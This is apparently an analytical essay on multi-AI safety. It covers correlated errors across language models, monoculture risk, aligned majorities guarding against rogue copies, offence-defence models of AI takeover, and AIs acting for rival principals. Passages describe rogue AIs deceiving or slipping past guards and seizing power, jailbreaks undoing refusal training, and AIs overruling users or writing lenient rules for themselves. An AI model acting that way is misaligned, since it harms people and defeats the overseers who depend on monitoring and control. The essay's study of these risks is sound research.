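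Even this calculation assumes that the five models' flaws are independent. Amodei doubts that they would be. In response to the suggestion that many AI systems could keep each other in check as humans do, he argues that humans vary enormously, whereas AI companies use broadly the same training and alignment methods, which may fail everywhere at once. Training is also so expensive that all systems may descend from very few base models. If the five models' flaws are fully independent, the chance that all five are flawed is one in ten billion. But if half of each model's 1% risk comes from a single technique that all five companies use, the chance is about one in 200.

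*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this kind of breakdown "monoculture collapse". A monoculture is a field planted with a single crop, which may yield well until a disease arrives that can kill every plant. In the same way, one malicious message or unfamiliar situation can make every agent that runs on the same model fail, and their agreement then makes the wrong answer look trustworthy. Companies mostly use one model anyway because maintaining several costs money. Different models can also fail together if they depend on the same supplier, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns of critical services that all rely on a small number of cloud companies.

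Testing agents one at a time can't reveal this danger. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) asks whether a bank's agents could together exceed the risk the bank is prepared to take, even if each looks acceptable alone. With the five models above, the agents could easily exceed it. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the UK Treasury Committee has recommended stress tests designed for AI in finance by the end of 2026.

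Adults have different genes, upbringings, jobs and beliefs, so no ordinary event turns a fifth of a town's parents against their children at once. But adults can do harm together when they obey the same people and hear the same lies. In Rwanda in 1994, well over a hundred thousand people took part in killing their neighbours, including children, within about three months.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

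If models from different companies tend to go wrong in different ways, a world with many models is safer than one with many copies of a single model. Researchers have mostly used exam questions to test whether models' errors differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models, drawn from 71 on one public leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guesses among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guesses.

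Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors. But so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this trend continued, superhuman AIs would be more alike in their errors than today's models are.

A shared mistake can come from a tempting wrong answer rather than from shared training. Two children who have never met may both say that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, analysed data from the same two leaderboards. When they allowed for how difficult each answer choice was, much of the extra agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

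However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model shares a weakness, the questions that expose it just look hard. When Jo and colleagues examined only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated, and the similarity appeared only after they added models from other companies. They conclude that they can't tell whether the models on the first leaderboard are independent or so alike that the method can't detect the similarity. Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers, so they don't come from opposing sides.

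The attack gets through for now under either explanation, but the two call for different remedies. If guards miss it because companies trained them all alike, a differently trained guard might catch it. If they miss it because it is very hard to spot, variety won't help and people need better guards.

A formula shows how much a second opinion is worth. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's errors, a measure of how large they typically are, and let ρ be the average correlation between two agents' errors. If *N* agents average their judgments, the variance of the result is

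(1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ²

Only the first part shrinks as more agents join. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to describe the minimum risk that remains however many agents take part. The formula also implies that *N* agents are worth only *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that when agents running on the same model answered forecasting questions, their errors had a correlation of 0.68. Ten such agents were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. At that correlation, a million would be worth only about 1.5. Ten agents working together through a market were right 67.6% of the time, and a single agent was right 70.2% of the time. That difference is within the margin of error, but there was no sign of any benefit from having ten.

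Using three companies' models may not help much either. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes he already knew. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three together were about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in a crowd. The measure itself probably explains part of the difference, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. But the human forecasters on the website that supplied the questions were, as a group, far more accurate than any of the three models, which suggests that people could still add something to the AIs' judgment.

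Other evidence is less worrying. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared ten models on 62 questions and found one group whose errors remained very similar after allowing for difficulty, with an average correlation of 0.84. But Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini had a correlation of only 0.09 with each other, whereas Spiro had found 0.74 for the same two families on forecasts. Two models can evidently make similar errors on one test and largely unrelated errors on another, so no single figure can describe how independent they are.

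Telling agents to be different may not be enough. In the coordination games of *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models were much better than people at choosing the same action as one another, but much worse at choosing different ones. This would help rogue copies that had to act together without communicating, and would hinder guards that had to look in different places.

None of these experiments measured loyalty. A model can be wrong about Australia without being disposed to harm anyone, so shared errors are only indirect evidence that many models would turn against people at the same time. But aligned agents can still do damage together. Ross and colleagues put copies of one model into a simulated market along with traders who bought and sold at random. When the AIs had accurate information, adding more of them kept the price closer to the true value. The researchers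 then gave every AI the same false market commentary, claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In markets with only AI traders, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

The AIs were trying to trade well throughout, and the same lie misled all of them. A rogue AI trying to get past a million loyal guards might also use one lie to deceive them all. In a separate test of seven models, the more capable ones also behaved more alike, even after the researchers removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the true value. Coming from the same company made no significant difference.

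### Outnumbering the attackers

Barak thinks the world could survive even a hostile superhuman AI if aligned ones were stronger. He thinks the danger depends on an attacker's power relative to everybody else's. His example in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Those weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is an isolated country that ranks 178th in income per person.

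He measures power roughly by computing power. Some computing power goes to attackers, some to defenders, and the rest to ordinary business. Intelligence makes both attackers and defenders more effective, so the present peace should last as long as the defenders keep a large enough lead. He therefore wants a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power to go to safety.

Barak's argument is very strong for scattered failures but much weaker for correlated ones, because the size of the defenders' lead depends on how the failures happen. Suppose there are ten million agents and a tenth of the aligned ones work on defence. If 100 agents fail, the defenders outnumber them by about 10,000 to 1. If one of the five models fails, its two million agents become attackers and face only 800,000 defenders. Even if every aligned agent dropped its other work to help, the defenders would outnumber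 the attackers by only 4 to 1.

He adds that very large attacks are disproportionately difficult, since killing a thousand people in one attack is harder than killing them in many small ones. He also suspects that the planners of Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001 would have held back if they had foreseen that the attacks would mostly fail to advance their aims. Cleverer attackers might attack less often, but they would also choose the attacks that work.

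North Korea is a less comforting example from inside the country. Other states have contained its government, but they haven't rescued the roughly 26 million people who live under it, and a famine there in the 1990s killed at least several hundred thousand. Children in a violent home are in a similar position when the police only keep the father from hurting other families. If a town depended on one company's AI for its food, medicine and news, and that AI became misaligned, aligned AIs elsewhere might protect every other town but come too late to save this one.

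North Korea's leaders also want to stay alive, which makes it possible to deter them. An AI might not mind being switched off once it had achieved its goal.

### If only one AI in ten were aligned

In a draft for a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether superhuman AI is likely to produce one dominant system or many powerful ones, which they call the polarity problem. They think a multipolar world would probably be safer. Their argument assumes, pessimistically, that each new AI has only a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is friendly. If there are very many AIs and none dominates, about a tenth of them will be on people's side. People might then have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in alliances.

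This argument also requires the AIs to fail independently. If each has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one of ten separately built AIs is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With fifty, it is over 99%. If the fifty are copies of five separately built models, it is 41%. If those five models all succeed or fail together because they share a training method, it is 10%, however many AIs there are.

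Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built by anything like current methods would kill everyone, accept a version of the argument. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?* they write that if people could make one AI in ten good, they might get a tenth of the universe by building a great many and hoping that the good ones struck a deal. But they think developers are far below 10%, because an AI has to care about people in just the right way and today's training isn't precise enough to achieve that. On their view, a thousand AIs with slightly different strange aims would be no better for people than one.

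Competition between uncaring AIs might protect people. Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, suggests that an AI might stop a rival from exterminating people because human extinction would benefit the rival more. This protection would last only while people's deaths would give one AI an advantage over another. If all the AIs wanted the land, they could agree to divide it.

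Yudkowsky and Soares mainly dispute whether anyone can align AI. But their narrower point, that at least some AIs must specifically want people to flourish, still stands even if most AIs are aligned. Value-aligned AIs would want this, while intent-aligned AIs would work for it only if their principals wanted it.

### Who is ready first

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein go on to model whether the first very powerful AI could eliminate its rivals. Let *A* be the time it needs to prepare an attack, *D* the time a rival needs to prepare a defence, and *L* the time by which the rival lags behind. The attack succeeds if

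*A* < *L* + *D*

If a rival is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare its defence, it will be ready on day 18, in time to meet an attack that takes 30 days to prepare. If it is 60 days behind and the attack takes 6 days to prepare, the rival loses long before it can begin its defence. Preparing as fast as the attacker is not enough, because the defender starts later.

This suggests that some failures are much more dangerous than others. A rogue copy of a model everybody already uses has no lead, so *L* is zero, and the aligned AIs only have to prepare their defence faster than it prepares its attack. A flaw in the newest and most capable model is worse, because the older models that should contain that model start out behind it. Aligned AIs may also be somewhat slower in general, since they have rules to follow.

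In the model, having more AIs favours defence, because an AI that wants to dominate has to defeat every rival. If it had a 90% chance against each of twenty rivals, and the contests were independent, its chance of defeating them all would be 0.9²⁰, or 12%. It also may not know whether it is in the lead, and if it isn't, another AI may strike while it is preparing its own attack. Both considerations make it more sensible to defend. But if all twenty rivals run the same software and one trick works on all of them, the chance of defeating them all is close to 90%.

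The penalty for failure also matters, because the model predicts that an AI with nothing to lose by failing will attack whenever it sees any chance of success. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AIs want power and would rather fight than bargain, which makes their model too pessimistic about a world where most AIs are aligned. But the model is too optimistic about AIs that merely want to hurt people, since they don't have to defeat every other AI first.

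### When attack is cheap

The offence-defence balance compares what an attacker must spend to cause a given harm with what a defender must spend to prevent it. In computer security, this balance can depend on how much both sides spend. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, drawing on earlier work by Garfinkel and Dafoe, imagine an attacker and a defender searching the same system for weaknesses. The attacker wins if he finds one the defender has missed.

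Suppose a piece of software has 100 weaknesses, all equally hard to find, and the defender fixes every one she finds. If each side finds one, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the one the attacker found. If the attacker finds 10 and the defender finds 90, the chance that she has fixed all 10 is about 33%, so she still usually loses. But if she finds all 100, she is safe from this kind of attack however clever the attacker is. Superhuman AI could therefore eventually make software much more secure, but the period before that might be very dangerous.

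Biological attacks may never reach such a point, because human bodies can't be patched the way software can. An attacker only has to release a disease once, while defenders have to notice it, make a vaccine or drug, and get it to billions of people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this worry in a 2019 paper. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated while governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, countries can't reliably solve problems together, and people have very different motives. He asks what would have happened if anybody could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. Only states have made one, because the uranium or plutonium happens to be difficult to produce. If it had been easy, a few people out of billions would surely have tried, and no police force could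 have watched everybody.

The aligned majority might not help if any failed agent could destroy a city before anyone could stop it. The top row of the table would then mean 100 cities destroyed a year, even though 99.999% of the agents were perfectly loyal. Amodei makes a milder version of this point in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he writes that a small fraction of misaligned AIs might use technologies that favour attackers, so good AIs would not always be an effective defence.

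Barak rejects Bostrom's hypothesis. He believes that if aligned AIs dominate, they will discover dangerous technologies first and give people time to prepare. He also thinks Bostrom underestimated governments, which quickly imposed harsh restrictions when COVID-19 arrived. But the pandemic is mixed evidence. Scientists designed a vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but most people could not get one until 2021, and millions died. Discovering a danger first helps only if a defence exists and there is time to deploy it.

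### AIs that watch one another

David Brin, a science-fiction writer, thinks people would feel safest if they saw a great diversity of "mega minds" that argued vigorously, kept to civil rules and held each other to account. Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* quotes his reasoning at length. Every mind deludes itself about something, he argues, and nobody can cure this alone, but other people can point out the delusions. He calls this practice reciprocal accountability and considers it central to every innovation of the Enlightenment. He expects it to work on AIs too, and compares creating them to raising children who may grow up stronger and more brilliant than their parents.

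Michael Anissimov, a writer on AI, objected that an AI might not care about being invited to join society, because humans took millions of years to evolve their readiness to respond to such invitations. Foresight Institute replied that gratitude isn't necessary, because civilisation offers its members such large advantages that joining would be an AI's only rational choice. Even if that is right, membership doesn't guarantee that an AI would treat the weak well. Cotton mill owners were respected members of British society while nine-year-olds worked for them.

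Brin's argument also requires minds with different delusions. Kim and colleagues tested this on a small scale by having one model grade other models' answers. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. It also underrated models more accurate than itself. An AI that checks other AIs might therefore approve mistakes it shares with related models and mark down models that are more accurate than it is.

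Barak puts more weight on detection than on prevention. He quotes his former colleague Butler Lampson, who used to say that an alarm, rather than a lock, keeps burglars out of a house. A large attack takes many steps, and any of them might reveal it. If guards have an independent 5% chance of noticing each of 100 steps, the attacker goes unnoticed only 0.6% of the time. But if they recognise 5% of all kinds of attack and always miss the rest, the attacker gets through 95% of the time, however many steps the guards watch.

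Guards can also mistake loyal agents for rogues. Suppose 100 of the ten million agents are rogue, and a test catches all of them but wrongly flags one loyal agent in a thousand. It will flag about 10,000 loyal agents, so about 99 out of every 100 flagged agents will be loyal. If guards immediately shut down every flagged agent, they might do more damage than the rogues would, especially if some of those agents run hospitals or power stations. But investigating first gives a fast attacker more time to do harm.

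An AI that correctly notices something wrong protects people only if it then acts. A value-aligned AI would have a reason to step in for anybody in danger. An intent-aligned AI that keeps a dentist's accounts has no reason to interrupt its work because another company's AI is behaving oddly, unless the dentist tells it to. Ten million such bookkeepers would be an aligned majority, but they would do little to protect people, like a crowd that walks past a crying child. A government or company would have to appoint some AIs to police the others and give them the power to shut suspects down. If those AIs were intent-aligned, they would use this power as that government or company wished.

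## When aligned AIs serve people in conflict

Even if every AI reliably does what its principal wants, people would still quarrel over land, money and power, and their AIs would take up these quarrels for them. If a factory owner doesn't mind poisoning a river, his intent-aligned AI will help him do it, and will take the poison into account only if it might get him fined. The fishermen downstream may have an equally reliable AI, and the two AIs would then work against each other in the dispute over the river. Alignment in this sense doesn't determine how the principals treat one another.

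### Two governments that would both prefer peace

Imagine two rival states, each with a superhuman AI that advises its government. Either could cripple the other with a surprise attack, but neither wants a war. The table uses invented numbers to show how good each outcome is for one government. The other government is in the same position.

| | The other state waits | The other state strikes |
|---|---|---|
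| This state waits | 80 | 0 |
| This state strikes | 60 | 20 |

Let *q* be the chance that the other state waits. Waiting is then worth 80*q*, and striking is worth 60*q* + 20(1 − *q*), so waiting is better if *q* is more than one half. Suppose a border incident lowers *q* to 0.4. Waiting is now worth 32 and striking 36, so the AI advises its government to strike. The other state's AI has seen the same incident and made the same calculation, and each AI knows this about the other, which lowers *q* further. Both governments get honest and competent advice, but they both strike and get 20 each, when they could have had 80 each if both had waited.

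*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on states racing to build superintelligence, calls this kind of situation a trust dilemma. A trust dilemma has two stable outcomes, one where both sides cooperate and one where neither does. If striking first were worth 90 rather than 60, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each AI would advise striking even if it were certain the other state would wait. The offence-defence balance partly determines which dilemma the governments face.

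The AI works out what its government wants, estimates what the other state will do, compares the results of waiting and striking, and reports its conclusion. Alignment ensures that it serves the right aims and reports honestly, and greater ability improves its estimates. But it still counts only the results for its own country's people. An AI that cared equally about both countries would add the two governments' results together. Waiting would then be worth 160 if the other state waited and 60 if it struck, while striking would be worth 60 if the other state waited and 40 if it struck. This AI would advise waiting whatever *q* was, even if an attack was certain, so its government might not want it as an adviser.

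Rivals can also fight because one of them is growing stronger. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions the hypothesis that Germany's fear of a rising Russia was a major cause of the First World War. Russia could not credibly promise not to use its future strength to expand.

An obedient AI doesn't solve this problem. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, distinguish static alignment, in which an AI shares its principal's present goals, from dynamic alignment, in which it also follows those goals as they change. A government's dynamically aligned AI could truthfully tell a nervous neighbouring country that the government has no plans to attack. But if the government changed its mind next year, the AI would help with the attack, so the neighbour would still have reason to fear one in later years.

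### Children whose guardians are enemies

Children can be in the same position. In the summer of 1943, British and American bombers killed more than 30,000 people in Hamburg, including thousands of children. Those children had parents who loved them, and many of the airmen had children too. Parents' care for their child keeps them from harming her, but it does little to protect her from their enemies. Those enemies can even be more dangerous because they care about their own children. A father may support bombing another city if he thinks it will protect his daughter.

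The same thing happens on a smaller scale in a bitter divorce. Each parent sincerely wants what is best for their son, and each hires a good lawyer. The case lasts two years and uses up the money they had saved for his education. Both lawyers serve their clients loyally, but nobody represents the boy. In many countries, a judge can appoint someone to represent only the child. That person may be no cleverer than the parents' lawyers, but she doesn't work for either parent.

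### Power for a few, or for everybody

The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that intent alignment is itself a source of catastrophic risk. An intent-aligned superhuman AI would do whatever its operators wanted, which might give them more power than nuclear weapons give anyone today. The first operators might use the AI to reduce poverty. But power could corrupt them, or worse people could replace them, and eventually somebody would use the AI for conquest or to set up a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow.

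Friederich thinks this danger lasts as long as aligned AI exists, whereas the danger from misalignment mostly ends once people have learned to prevent it. Even a small yearly risk adds up. If the operators had a 1% chance each year of catastrophically abusing their power, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 40% over fifty years and 87% over two hundred.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the argument depends on whom the AI is aligned to. An AI that serves only one group could leave everybody else under that group's power, but it could instead serve every being whose interests matter morally. So the definition of alignment alone doesn't show that power will be concentrated. They still expect alignment research to make misuse easier in practice, because a technique that makes an AI follow its designer's intentions works just as well when those intentions are bad.

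Giving many people their own AI would prevent a monopoly, but it would also spread destructive power. Suppose thousands of people or groups each had an obedient superhuman AI that could improve itself and build robot factories in secret. Sooner or later, one of them would order their AI to hide, prepare and take over. The others would know this, and some would consider acting first, as the two governments did. If each holder independently had a 0.1% chance per year of giving such an order, then with nine holders, the number of states with nuclear weapons, the chance of at least one such order in a given year would be 0.9%. With ten thousand holders, at least one such order would be practically certain. Tests for misalignment would give no warning, because the AI that carried out the order would be working as its builders intended.

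One problem with this argument is that if the first attacker could easily win, the first owner of such an AI could also easily stop others from building one, so the technology would never reach thousands of people. If stopping others is hard, later attackers should find it hard to win too. But an attack might be hard and still succeed, and the first owner might hold back from what a more ruthless person would later attempt. The nuclear standoff has lasted for decades, which is somewhat encouraging, but it has involved very few governments, each with a country to lose.

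### Better deals and harder promises

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some agreement that both would prefer to fighting. Superhuman AIs might be much better than diplomats at finding it.

Language models are not yet very good at finding the best deals for both sides. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of AI agents negotiated over several issues at once, and 96.2% of the pairs reached agreement. But only 0.7% of the agreements were Pareto optimal, meaning no other deal would have made one side better off without making the other worse off. The average deal wasted 20.5% of the value the two sides could have shared. On one issue both sides wanted the same thing, and 76.6% of the deals failed to give it to them. Dishonesty explains little of this, since the agents wasted nearly as much when they disclosed their interests honestly.

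More capable AIs will probably negotiate better. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied bargaining between buyers and suppliers. With the weakest group of models, 22.4% of the deals lost money for at least one side. The figure was 0.6% with a middle group and zero with the most capable models.

But finding a good deal doesn't ensure that anyone will keep it. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that no realistic commitment between states can change the relative payoffs when their survival is at stake. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) is more hopeful about how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't trample them if AI gave it a decisive military advantage. This seems hard if the rivals are already very confident that it would, but they are more likely to be uncertain, in which case some reassurance may be enough to avert a preventive war. In the example of the two governments,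 an agreement only has to keep *q* above one half.

AIs might help by checking that both sides keep their promises. An AI could inspect one government's computers and tell the other only whether it had found a forbidden weapon. Both governments would have to trust the inspector, so it could not work for either one.

Better information can also do harm. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that in some games an informed AI leaves a defender worse off than no AI would. Suppose a country is equally likely to be strong or weak, and its rival can't tell which. The rival makes a small attack that does 1 unit of damage, because a large one would be too risky against a strong defender. Now the country gets an honest AI that can reveal its strength. If the country is strong, the AI says so and the rival stays away. If the AI is silent, the rival concludes that the country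 is weak and makes a large attack that does 10 units of damage. The average damage rises from 1 to 5. The country would have done better if the AI had committed in advance to stay silent either way, but without that commitment a helpful AI will reveal the country's strength whenever it is strong.

### When one side has the better agent

Most conflicts are much smaller than wars, such as a disagreement over the price of a used bicycle. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) argues that as people hand such conflicts to AI agents, the agents compete in their place, which creates a new kind of inequality. A person with a weak agent may lose even if the agent is completely loyal to her.

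The best test so far is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), because it involved real people and their own belongings. The company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then traded in an online marketplace without consulting anyone.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. Participants didn't know how the runs differed, or which one would count, until they had completed a survey.

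In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In the two mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, Opus sold items for an estimated $2.68 more than Haiku and bought them for $2.45 less, each about a fifth of the $12 median price. One owner's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

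People with the weaker agent mostly didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on average. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. With so few people, this difference could easily be chance, or some of them may have noticed and the experiment was too small to show it.

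The disadvantage was also hypothetical, since the run that counted used Opus for everybody. The participants were volunteers from one company trading spare belongings with colleagues, and they might have checked prices more carefully if they had been trading a house. Still, a person who sees only her own deal can't easily tell what a better agent would have got for her.

Simulations have produced similar results. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain as both buyers and sellers of cars, electronics and property. Stronger models generally got better prices, and the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. With the weakest model selling, the choice of buyer changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, while with that model buying, the choice of seller changed it by up to 14.9 points. If this holds in real markets,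 shops will gain more from a strong agent than their customers will.

People may not choose the help that serves them best. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in which they could use an AI that advised them, one that coached them, or one that acted for them. They preferred the adviser but earned the most with the AI that acted for them.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes two proposed remedies. Everybody could have access to an agent of some basic standard, or agents could deal only with others of similar ability. It says neither is likely to be easy, and adds that personal agents could also reduce some inequalities, for instance by weakening online platforms' hold over their users. A tenant may still be better off with a mediocre AI lawyer than with no lawyer.

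### AIs that refuse

Builders can also limit what an AI will do for its principal. AI companies already train models to be harmless as well as helpful and honest, so a model should refuse a user who asks for help making a weapon.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that users keep finding prompts that get around such training, and that a little further training can undo it cheaply. Reliable alignment might put an end to trick prompts, but it would not stop a company or an army with full access to its own AI from retraining it without the limits. These limits therefore protect people much better from ordinary users than from those who build and own the AI, who are also the people Friederich worries about most.

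A value-aligned AI would refuse to help with a cruel plan even if nobody had written a rule against it. But it would also sometimes overrule its user when she was in the right, or when reasonable people could disagree. Suppose a mother in a custody dispute asks her AI for help, and it concludes that her son would be happier with his father. If it declines to argue her case, she will probably look for one that will. Governments would have an even stronger reason to want obedient AIs. If a country is being invaded, its AI might refuse to destroy a bridge that civilians also use, while the invader's AI would follow a similar order.

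Friederich accepts much of this downside. He suggests that democracies should aim for AI that serves society without taking orders from any particular person, roughly as a university or a constitutional court does. Such an AI could resist a president who tried to seize power, but it could also resist one who was right to correct it, and voters might be unable to tell which was happening.

### Law between people who disagree

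Some rules bind all adults, whoever a child's parents are, so children don't have to rely on every adult being kind. A driver must stop for a girl at a crossing even if he hates her father. Law is therefore a natural remedy for conflicts between the people AIs serve. An AI that obeyed the law would still fight for its user, but only by legal means, so it would overrule its user less often than a value-aligned AI would.

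In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) calls this approach legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. He discusses two reasons people obey the law. One is fear of punishment. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised people who want to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about what will happen to him. The other reason is what the philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view, which means treating the law as a standard for one's own conduct and following it even when nobody is watching.

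Kolt doubts that punishment would work on superhuman AI, because people might be unable to switch such an AI off and it might not mind the penalty. Hart's approach would be safer, but nobody knows how to make an AI feel bound by the law rather than merely behave as if it were. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, whom Kolt quotes, expects that an AI told by its owner to make as much profit as legally possible would find loopholes too strange for people to notice. Given the same instruction, an AI that took the internal point of view would also consider what each law was for.

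Current laws may also be poorly suited to AI systems. Negligence law judges conduct against what a reasonable person would do, and most crimes require a guilty mind. Billions of AI decisions could each be lawful and still do great damage together. Kolt also reports that obeying the law is not among the "hard constraints" in the document that guides Claude's behaviour. He suggests that lawmakers could require every such document to begin with a section on legal compliance that overrides the rest.

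Legal alignment would help the two governments in the example only if both accepted the same law. The United Nations Charter forbids states to attack one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. If each government knew that the other's AI would refuse to help with an illegal attack, *q* would rise and both could afford to wait. But governments that strike first often call it self-defence. Each would want its AI to accept its own reading of the Charter, and no international police force could make it use a different one. Law is much more likely to settle quarrels within a country, where a court can enforce its judgments against both sides.

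Even there, someone has to enforce and amend the law, and AIs may come to do both. According to Kolt, a city in Brazil used AI to draft legislation in 2023, the United Arab Emirates plans to do so nationally, and some American federal judges use AI to research and draft opinions. He expects AI agents could later detect tax fraud or traffic offences, and eventually decide which laws to enforce and against whom. An AI might then write the rules that apply to it. Kolt gives the example of an AI that writes lenient rules for cryptocurrency because strict ones would hinder its own transactions. Another AI might judge whether the first had broken the rules, and if both ran on the same model, they would share its legal reasoning and its blind spots.

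A reliably aligned AI would have no such interest of its own, but its principal might. An intent-aligned AI drafting banking rules for a ministry would write what the minister wanted, and a company that supplied enforcement agents could tell them to overlook its own offences. Kolt warns of this, and also of a government whose agents enforce every law perfectly. People have often changed unjust laws by breaking them openly, as black students did in 1960 when they sat at whites-only lunch counters in the American South. An AI that caught every offence immediately could end such a protest before anybody heard about it.

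Kolt doesn't say who should make the final decisions. Legislators could keep the sole right to pass laws, and courts could use AIs from a different supplier than the police do, so that a single company or ministry couldn't control both. This would make corruption harder, but legislators would still have to understand what they were voting on. If AIs write laws faster than people can read them, or in terms people can't understand, the formal right to amend the law may mean very little, a danger Kolt calls legal disempowerment. Legislators would probably ask an AI to explain the bill, and they would need to be sure who controlled that AI.

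## Keeping a share of power through AI agents

A ten-year-old who inherits a farm can't run it herself, but a trustee can. He buys seed, negotiates with the bank, and sues a neighbour who moves the fence. If he is honest and as capable as the farmers nearby, she will own about as much of the valley at eighteen as she did at ten. She doesn't need to know about farming or to have decided what she wants the farm for.

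People might keep their share of the world's power through AI agents that work for them. In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith distinguished work from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a guard for their children leave the work to him, but what he guards depends on what they care about. Carlsmith expects AI eventually to do almost every job better than people can. People's values could still shape the future if AIs that capable worked for them.

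### Ninety-nine groups and one AI

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, gives an argument that this could work:

1. An unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources. People control the other 99%, and they have aligned AIs that are just as capable.
2. People divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI.
3. Whatever the unaligned AI does to gain influence over the long-run future, each group can do something equivalent.
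4. Each group should therefore end up with as much influence as the AI on average, which gives people 99% in total.

The third step is to assume that an aligned AI can copy the strategies an unaligned AI uses to gain influence, and use them on behalf of humans. This is called the strategy-stealing assumption, a name taken from the mathematics of games. For example, if the unaligned AI gets rich by building factories, an aligned AI can build factories too and pay the profits into a human's account. Christiano means "flexible" influence, which people can decide how to use later. This matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

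Step 4 relies on a proof in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In these games, players divide a fixed prize under rules that treat them all alike. Taylor shows that if a coalition contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1, it can secure at least that fraction of the prize on average. The coalition forms *k* − 1 teams, each as large as the group of remaining players, and each team independently chooses its moves with the same probabilities as that group. By symmetry, each of the *k* groups gets 1/*k* of the prize on average, so the coalition gets (*k* − 1)/*k*. Setting *k* = 100 gives Christiano's 99% and 1%.

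The proof requires the coalition to know how its opponents choose their moves and be able to choose the same way. Taylor points out that real ways of gaining resources depend on circumstances such as location. An AI that controls the only port on a coast can charge every ship that lands, and its inland rivals can't copy this. The guarantee is also weaker for smaller majorities. A coalition with just under two-thirds of the players can be sure of only half the prize.

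More importantly, the proof guarantees a share of power to people as a group, but not to any particular person. Taylor also shows that some games let a bare majority take nearly everything. Suppose 100 players each choose one of 1,000 symbols, and those who chose the most popular symbol share the prize. If 51 of them secretly agree on a randomly chosen symbol, each outsider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching it, so the 51 expect more than 99.9% of the prize. The owners of 51% of the world's aligned AI might similarly shut out the owners of the other 49%, even though all of them are human. A family that owns nothing when the competition begins has no share to keep, even if its AI can copy the best strategies.

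### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, which fall into a few groups:

| What goes wrong | Failures on Christiano's list |
|---|---|
| Those who should act for people stop doing so | Misaligned AI; institutions with aims of their own; values that change between generations |
| People are easier to hurt or mislead than software | Threats to their lives; manipulation of the people whom AIs obey; some ideas being easier to spread than others |
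| The other side will do things that people won't or can't | Threats to destroy everything; reckless technology; easy alliances between AIs with simple goals; spending everything on the future |
| Unclear | Influence through simulated civilisations |

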